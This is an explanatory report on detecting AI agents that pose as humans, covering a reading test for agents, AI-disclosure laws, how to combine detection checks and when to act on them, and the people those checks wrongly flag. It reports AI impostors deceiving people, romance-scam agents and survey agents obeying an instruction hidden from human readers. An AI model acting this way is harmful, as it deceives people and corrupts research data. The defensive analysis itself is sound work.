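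### A reading test that keeps out scripts

In October 2026, Xu and Li of Nankai University proposed testing whether an agent really uses a language model. They note in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a simple script can use an agent's valid signature, just as a bot can log in with a person's password. Websites that welcome agents may want to keep out scripts that submit junk at almost no cost.

In their test, the website fills in a story template from a private collection with random names and facts to make a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then asks the visitor a question about it. The website can calculate the answer from the facts it inserted, while the visitor has to read the report. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, with typical times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4% right.

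The better script's score is a weakness because, if the script could keep trying new questions, it would have a 91% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Xu and Li suggest removing questions that simple scripts can solve, and a website could also limit attempts. An operator could still use a model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards.

They also recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, several scripts and several agents. Four classifiers identified the type of visitor correctly 95.8% of the time on average, and their only mistakes were confusing scripts and agents with each other. But the final test included just 24 human visits, from four people, so even with no errors on those visits, the classifiers could still wrongly flag about 12% of people.

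Under the proposal, a visitor who claims to be an agent has to prove it. This would be of limited use against AI impostors, which claim to be human and so would not take the test.

### Legal duties to disclose AI

Several laws now require operators or AI companies to reveal that AI is involved. Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the broadest.

| Law | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California bot law | July 2019 | Disclose a bot used to mislead people into a purchase or a vote |
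| Utah AI law | May 2024 | Tell consumers who ask; some professions must do so unasked in high-risk cases |
| Maine chatbot law | September 2025 | Tell consumers if a business's chatbot could pass for human |
| California companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Tell users if a reasonable person could think the companion is human |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2026, after a delay from January | Large providers mark images, video and audio, and offer a free detector |
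| EU Article 50: telling people and labelling | 2 August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with AI; label deepfakes and some public-interest text |
| EU Article 50: machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones | Providers mark generated text, images, audio and video |

The delay in the last row came from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). The extra four months covered only systems already on the market. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the grace period ended on 2 December and that companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

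Article 50 covers AI agents even though the Act has no separate category for them. The European Commission's guidance, as Uuk summarises it, applies the transparency rules to an agent intended to interact with people or generate content. A company selling a dating agent would therefore have to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI.

The separate duty to label text is much narrower. *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, by the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that the duty generally applies to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. It does not apply if a human has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A student's essay or a private letter would not need a label under this rule.

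Companies can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how the code combines signed records with invisible watermarks, and Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* notes that the Commission has formally judged the code adequate. The code remains voluntary, and the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that national enforcement of the rules is still untested. As of March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point.

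### Who obeys first

Honest operators will be the first to follow disclosure rules because they have a reputation, customers and money to lose. Romance scammers are already committing fraud, so another offence is unlikely to matter much to them. A regulator also has to find operators before fining them, and those running impostors are hiding.

Disclosure removes honest agents from the search, but this may help only a little. Suppose a website has 99,000 people and 1,000 agents, of which 100 are impostors, and its check flags 90% of agents and 2% of people. It flags 2,880 accounts, of which 3% are impostors. If the 900 honest agents all declare themselves and the website stops checking them, it flags 2,070 accounts, of which 4% are impostors and the rest are people.

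Labels could even make unlabeled agents more convincing as humans. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without one. Users accustomed to seeing labels on agents may similarly assume that an account without a label is human.

Disclosure rules could still be useful after an impostor was exposed. American law has long required people who act for a foreign government to notify the authorities, which no deep-cover spy would do. When the FBI arrested the Russian network in 2010, that law meant prosecutors did not have to prove that its members had stolen secrets. All ten defendants in the New York court pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as unregistered agents of a foreign government.

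## Combining the checks and acting on suspicion

The FBI collected evidence for ten years before it arrested members of the Russian spy network in 2010, but a website operator has to judge thousands of accounts a day, usually from a few quick checks that each leave a lot of doubt. Combining the checks can reduce that doubt, but the result may still justify only one more question to the user, not closing the account.

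### A second check on the same accounts

The earlier website has 100,000 accounts, 0.5% of which belong to AI agents. Its check has a likelihood ratio of 45, so an account that fails has about an 18% chance of belonging to an agent. The website then gives the accounts that failed a second check. If this check is independent of the first and has a ratio of 10, an account that fails both has about a 69% chance of belonging to an agent. If it mostly repeats the first and has a ratio of only 2 among these accounts, the chance is about 31%.

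| Accounts | Agents | Genuine users | Share that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Failed the first check | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| Also failed an independent second check | 360 | 159 | 69% |
| Also failed an overlapping second check | 360 | 796 | 31% |

In both cases the second check catches 80% of the remaining agents and would wrongly flag 8% of ordinary users. The cases differ in how many of the 1,990 genuine users who failed the first check also fail the second. If the checks are independent, 8% of them do, so the second check flags agents at 10 times the rate of genuine users. If the same habit trips both checks, perhaps 40% do, and the ratio drops to 2. A vendor who had tested the second check on ordinary users would report a ratio of 10 in either case. To find the right ratio, the website has to try the second check on real people who have already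 failed the first.

An account that fails the first check but passes a second, independent check still has almost a 5% chance of belonging to an agent, about nine times the base rate.

### Which checks repeat each other

Two checks are independent if failing one doesn't make failing the other more likely, both among agents and among genuine people. You can judge this by looking for a shared cause. Mouse movement and typing rhythm both depend on how someone controls a computer, so a person who dictates and navigates by voice may fail both. A call to a former employer doesn't depend on that, so it is a much better second check.

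A person can fail checks on different subjects for the same reason. A recent immigrant may write simple English that a text detector mistakes for AI writing, miss a question about American childhoods, and have a short record in American databases. All three results would come from her recent move, so an employer who treated them as independent warnings would overestimate the evidence against her.

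*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports error rates for several checks that Prolific tried on 125 people and on five agents that each took the survey 25 times. The likelihood ratios follow from those rates.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 24 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 14 |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3.4 |
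| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 1.5 |

Multiplying the first two ratios would give more than 300, but the true combined figure is probably much lower because reCAPTCHA also uses a visitor's behaviour on the page. Gordon reports each check separately, so the overlap is unknown.

Agents also differ in which checks they fail. Rilla and colleagues ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. Two agents failed reCAPTCHA every time, two others always tried to paste text, and the remaining five always followed an instruction hidden from human readers. Together, the three checks caught all 360 runs. But only 43 runs (12%) failed two of the three, so a rule that required two failures would have missed the other 317.

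Flagging anyone who fails a single check increases the number of people wrongly flagged. If each of three checks wrongly flags 3% of people, together they may wrongly flag up to 9%. That is acceptable if the next step is a closer look, but not if it is a ban.

Written answers are a promising second check alongside behaviour. In the study by Rilla and colleagues, the agents that ran on open models came closest to human timing but differed most from people in what they wrote. However, a real person who pastes an answer from ChatGPT can fail both checks.

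### How sure to be before acting

The certainty an action needs depends on the harm it does if it is wrong:

minimum probability = cost of acting against a genuine person ÷ (that cost + cost of leaving an impostor alone)

Suppose a website considers closing a genuine user's account 20 times as bad as leaving one agent alone until the next review. It should close an account only if the chance that it belongs to an agent is above 95%. If asking a genuine user for one more proof is a tenth as bad as leaving an agent alone, a 9% chance is enough to ask. So failing the first check in the example justifies asking for more proof, but even two independent failures don't justify closing the account. Failing a third independent check with a ratio of 10 would raise the probability to about 96%, which is above the threshold for closing it.

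The table applies this to three settings. The percentages are rough judgements that each organisation should adjust to its own costs.

| | Social platform | Remote employer | Survey panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Posting speed and technical traces | Past jobs and documents, confirmed at the source | Browser traits and behaviour |
| What triggers the next | Signs of automation | A mismatch, or access to sensitive systems | A flag, or an odd written answer |
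| Next check | Proof that a person is present | Live interview about facts from a former manager | Review of written answers |
| At about 20% | Ask for that proof | Ask the applicant to explain | Message the participant |
| At about 70% | Limit posting and payments | Withhold or restrict system access | Leave the answers out, but pay |
| Above about 95% | Close the account | Withdraw the offer or dismiss | Refuse payment |

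Reddit adopted a version of the platform procedure in March 2026. According to TechSpot, unusually rapid posting or technical anomalies trigger a request to verify that the user is human. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that users can do so with Face ID or a passkey, a login key that they unlock on their own device. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Restricting them first makes sense because some real users have no suitable device. Passing proves only that somebody unlocked a device, so the platform still has to watch what the account does next.

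An employer should finish checking records before the new worker can do damage. The FBI advises companies to confirm past jobs and education directly, give no system access until the background check is complete, and send equipment only to the address on the worker's identity documents. It also suggests saving images from the interview to compare with the person in later meetings. The comparison can expose a front person who did the interview and then disappeared, but not one who keeps joining video calls while an AI agent does the work.

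Survey researchers can set aside a suspicious answer without punishing the person who gave it. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes rejecting a submission, which withholds payment and marks the participant's record, from excluding it from the analysis. When there is only suspicion, researchers should almost always exclude the submission rather than reject it. They should write down their exclusion rule before collecting data, then repeat the analysis with the suspicious answers included and report any change in the result. The second analysis is useful because exclusion can do harm. For example, if a check mostly removes disabled people, the survey no longer represents them.

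### Watching, adding friction, confronting and exposing

Counterintelligence services often prefer to watch a suspect for a while, because identifying the suspect's contacts can be more useful than an arrest. The FBI followed the cash that Christopher Metsos buried and found out who came to collect it. But the suspect may leave, as Artem Shmyrev did. Devices he left behind in Brazil contained messages to his wife, another Russian officer, who was working in Greece. According to the NZ Herald, she abruptly left Greece at around the same time.

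An AI impostor's escape matters less than a spy's, since the platform keeps the logs and the operator can open another account. The main drawback of watching is that the harm continues in the meantime. A platform might reasonably watch a group of spam accounts for a few days to find the rest, then close them all at once so that the operator can't learn from each removal. But it shouldn't wait while an account is asking a lonely person for money.

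Adding friction means making an action slower or harder without accusing anyone. Jack Barsky failed to get an American passport because of a routine question about his high school, although the official suspected nothing. A ten-second online check is a minor delay for one customer, but an operator with 10,000 accounts would need about 28 hours to pass it for all of them, unless software could do it. Pogorelec reports that Cequence recommends saving such checks for payments and changes to account control. Agents only read pages or compared products in 85% of the 281,627 agent visits Cequence sampled, so most visits would not face a check.

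Confronting a spy could produce another name, as when Leonard Lebedinskiy identified Maria Dobrova. An AI agent has no prison sentence to avoid, and a well-prepared one will probably deny that it is an AI. An employer should instead confront the front person, who has a bank account and a signed contract, but only after securing the evidence. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), legal advice from the firm Holland & Knight, recommends preserving logs and restricting access as soon as there is a factual basis for concern. It also warns that if the worker is North Korean, employment law may require the employer to pay final wages that sanctions law forbids.

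Brazil turned to exposing spies because its only criminal case was the false-document charge against Sergey Cherkasov. Russia claimed he was a wanted drug dealer and requested his extradition. Brazilian prosecutors replied that they would then have to hold him longer to investigate. For the officers who had already left, investigators decided that exposure was worse for a spy than arrest, so they turned to Interpol.

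The document charge has a simple equivalent online. A platform can act against an account for using a stranger's photographs without proving that software wrote its messages. An employer can dismiss someone for false papers without knowing whether a person in Pyongyang or an AI agent did the work.

Exposure is harder to copy from spy-catching, because naming an account achieves little if the operator can replace it in minutes. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts every day, according to CyberInsider. Sharing details that are harder to replace, such as a bank account or delivery address, is more useful. Welling and colleagues expect dismissed North Korean workers to reapply under new names, with CVs that draw on what they learned inside the company. They suggest comparing new applicants' addresses, bank details and portfolios with those from earlier cases. Publicly accusing a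 named person requires more certainty than sharing these details, because a later correction may not undo the damage.

A platform can also limit what new accounts can do and lift the limits gradually as they build up a good history. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes tokens that would let visitors prove such a history without revealing who they are. Such limits would slow down operators who need many accounts at once, but they wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who spent two years earning trust.

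### People whom the checks wrongly flag

Second-language writers are at particular risk of being wrongly suspected. Text detectors have wrongly flagged many of their essays, and investigators can make the same mistake by hand. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with other governments in July, lists unnatural expressions in a profile as a warning sign, but also notes that North Koreans may use language models to write convincing profiles. An employer who relied on this sign could pass a prepared impostor and reject an honest immigrant who wrote without help. Welling and colleagues advise American employers to apply the same checks to all applicants for similar jobs and never to choose whom to check by accent or surname, because that could break discrimination law.

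The alert recommends looking for several signs together, but some of them overlap. Long log-ins and high working hours are nearly the same fact, and a person working two jobs could show both.

Some providers recognize that bot checks can misjudge disabled users, but there is little data on how often this happens. Prolific tells researchers that accessibility tools can cause a mixed result on its bot check, and Cloudflare lists visually impaired people who use screen readers among those whose browsing no longer fits the expected human pattern. Neither gives an error rate for these users.

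People who use AI openly form a much larger group. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform reported using language models for written survey answers. Whether that is misconduct depends on the instructions. Reddit lets people post AI-written text, so a check for AI writing there would flag users who had broken no rule. Rilla and colleagues told participants that admitting to AI use would not affect their pay. Fewer people will admit to it if they are punished for doing so.

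When few submissions involve AI, even a check with a low error rate can wrongly flag a large share of the submissions it catches. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* tells participants that its checks wrongly flag 0.6% of genuine submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help in about 1% of submissions by regular ChatGPT users. If 1% of submissions were assisted, a check with Prolific's error rate that caught every case would flag ten assisted submissions and about six honest ones in every thousand. If 10% were assisted, which is more plausible in studies with a lot of writing, about 95% of the flags would be correct.

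Manual review doesn't reliably fix this. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compared human reviewers' judgements of survey responses with an automated detector's. In one set of responses, the detector flagged ten that the reviewers had considered legitimate, scoring nine of them as 100% AI-generated. In another, it gave a 0% score to ten responses that the reviewers found suspicious. Nobody knows whether the reviewers or the detector were right. Many answers were also too short for the detector to analyse.

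### What an appeal needs

People need to know roughly what went wrong before they can appeal. A customer who is told "Your typing looked automated" can explain that she uses dictation software, while an AI agent's operator still won't know exactly which measurement to change. The customer then needs a different kind of check, because the first one would make the same mistake again. Her appeal should be heard by someone who did not make the original decision and has the power to reverse it.

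Prolific's procedure meets some of these conditions. Participants can write to the researcher who rejected them and then open a formal dispute. Staff also review a case thoroughly before putting an account on hold. But repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban that the support team can't lift or shorten, and someone whose assistive software causes false flags could be flagged in every study.

Impostors can appeal too, and a language model can write a moving complaint in seconds. The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the complaint, such as a short call or a document shown in person. Applicants should have more than one option, because a deaf applicant may not be able to take the call.

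An organisation should record how many appeals succeed, but it can't treat that number as its false-alarm rate. Rilla and colleagues paid people £0.75 for their survey, and few who were wrongly flagged would spend an hour disputing the loss of that amount. To estimate the rate, it is better to investigate a random sample of flagged people who did not appeal.

General suspicion also burdens people who never fail a check. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half of the employers had added an extra human interview, which slows hiring. Spending an extra half-hour on each of 200 candidates takes an employer 100 hours, and if 0.5% of candidates are impostors, only one of those 200 would be.

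### Judging conduct or checking for a human

Many organisations could avoid some of these mistakes by asking what an account does instead of what it is. Cloudflare argues that website owners want some bots and don't want some humans, so their real concerns are attacks, excessive traffic and fraud. An account that tries thousands of stolen passwords is harmful whoever runs it. Cequence says its analysis of behaviour blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of that traffic looked too human for conventional bot scores to catch. Cloudflare and Cequence both sell such protection, but the argument doesn't depend on their products. A blind customer who uses a screen reader to buy a kettle has done nothing wrong, so a rule about conduct gives no reason to block her.

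The same approach helps with poor survey data. Most of it comes from people, not bots, according to papers described by the Association for Psychological Science. Prolific lets researchers refuse payment for gibberish or for finishing exceptionally fast, which it defines as three standard deviations below the average time. Researchers can apply either rule without deciding whether a human was responsible.

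Judging conduct has two weaknesses. It may come too late, because a romance scammer can behave perfectly until the first request for money. It can also miss harm that accounts cause only as a group. A thousand polite accounts that each post one comment may break no rule individually but still make a view falsely appear to have majority support, so a platform has to judge what the group does.

Even an AI agent that reads every survey question carefully and gives thoughtful answers will make the results wrong, because the researcher wanted to know what people think. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* adds that real participants who consult AI while forming their answers can leave data that look human but contain the model's distortions. A survey therefore needs the participants' own answers as well as proof that a human is present.

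Voting has a simpler requirement, since each eligible person gets one vote whether or not they have thought about it. Public consultations fall between the two. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted under invented names. An agency can accept good arguments from an AI agent, but before it reports how many citizens support a rule, it has to check that each name belongs to a real person who agreed to sign.
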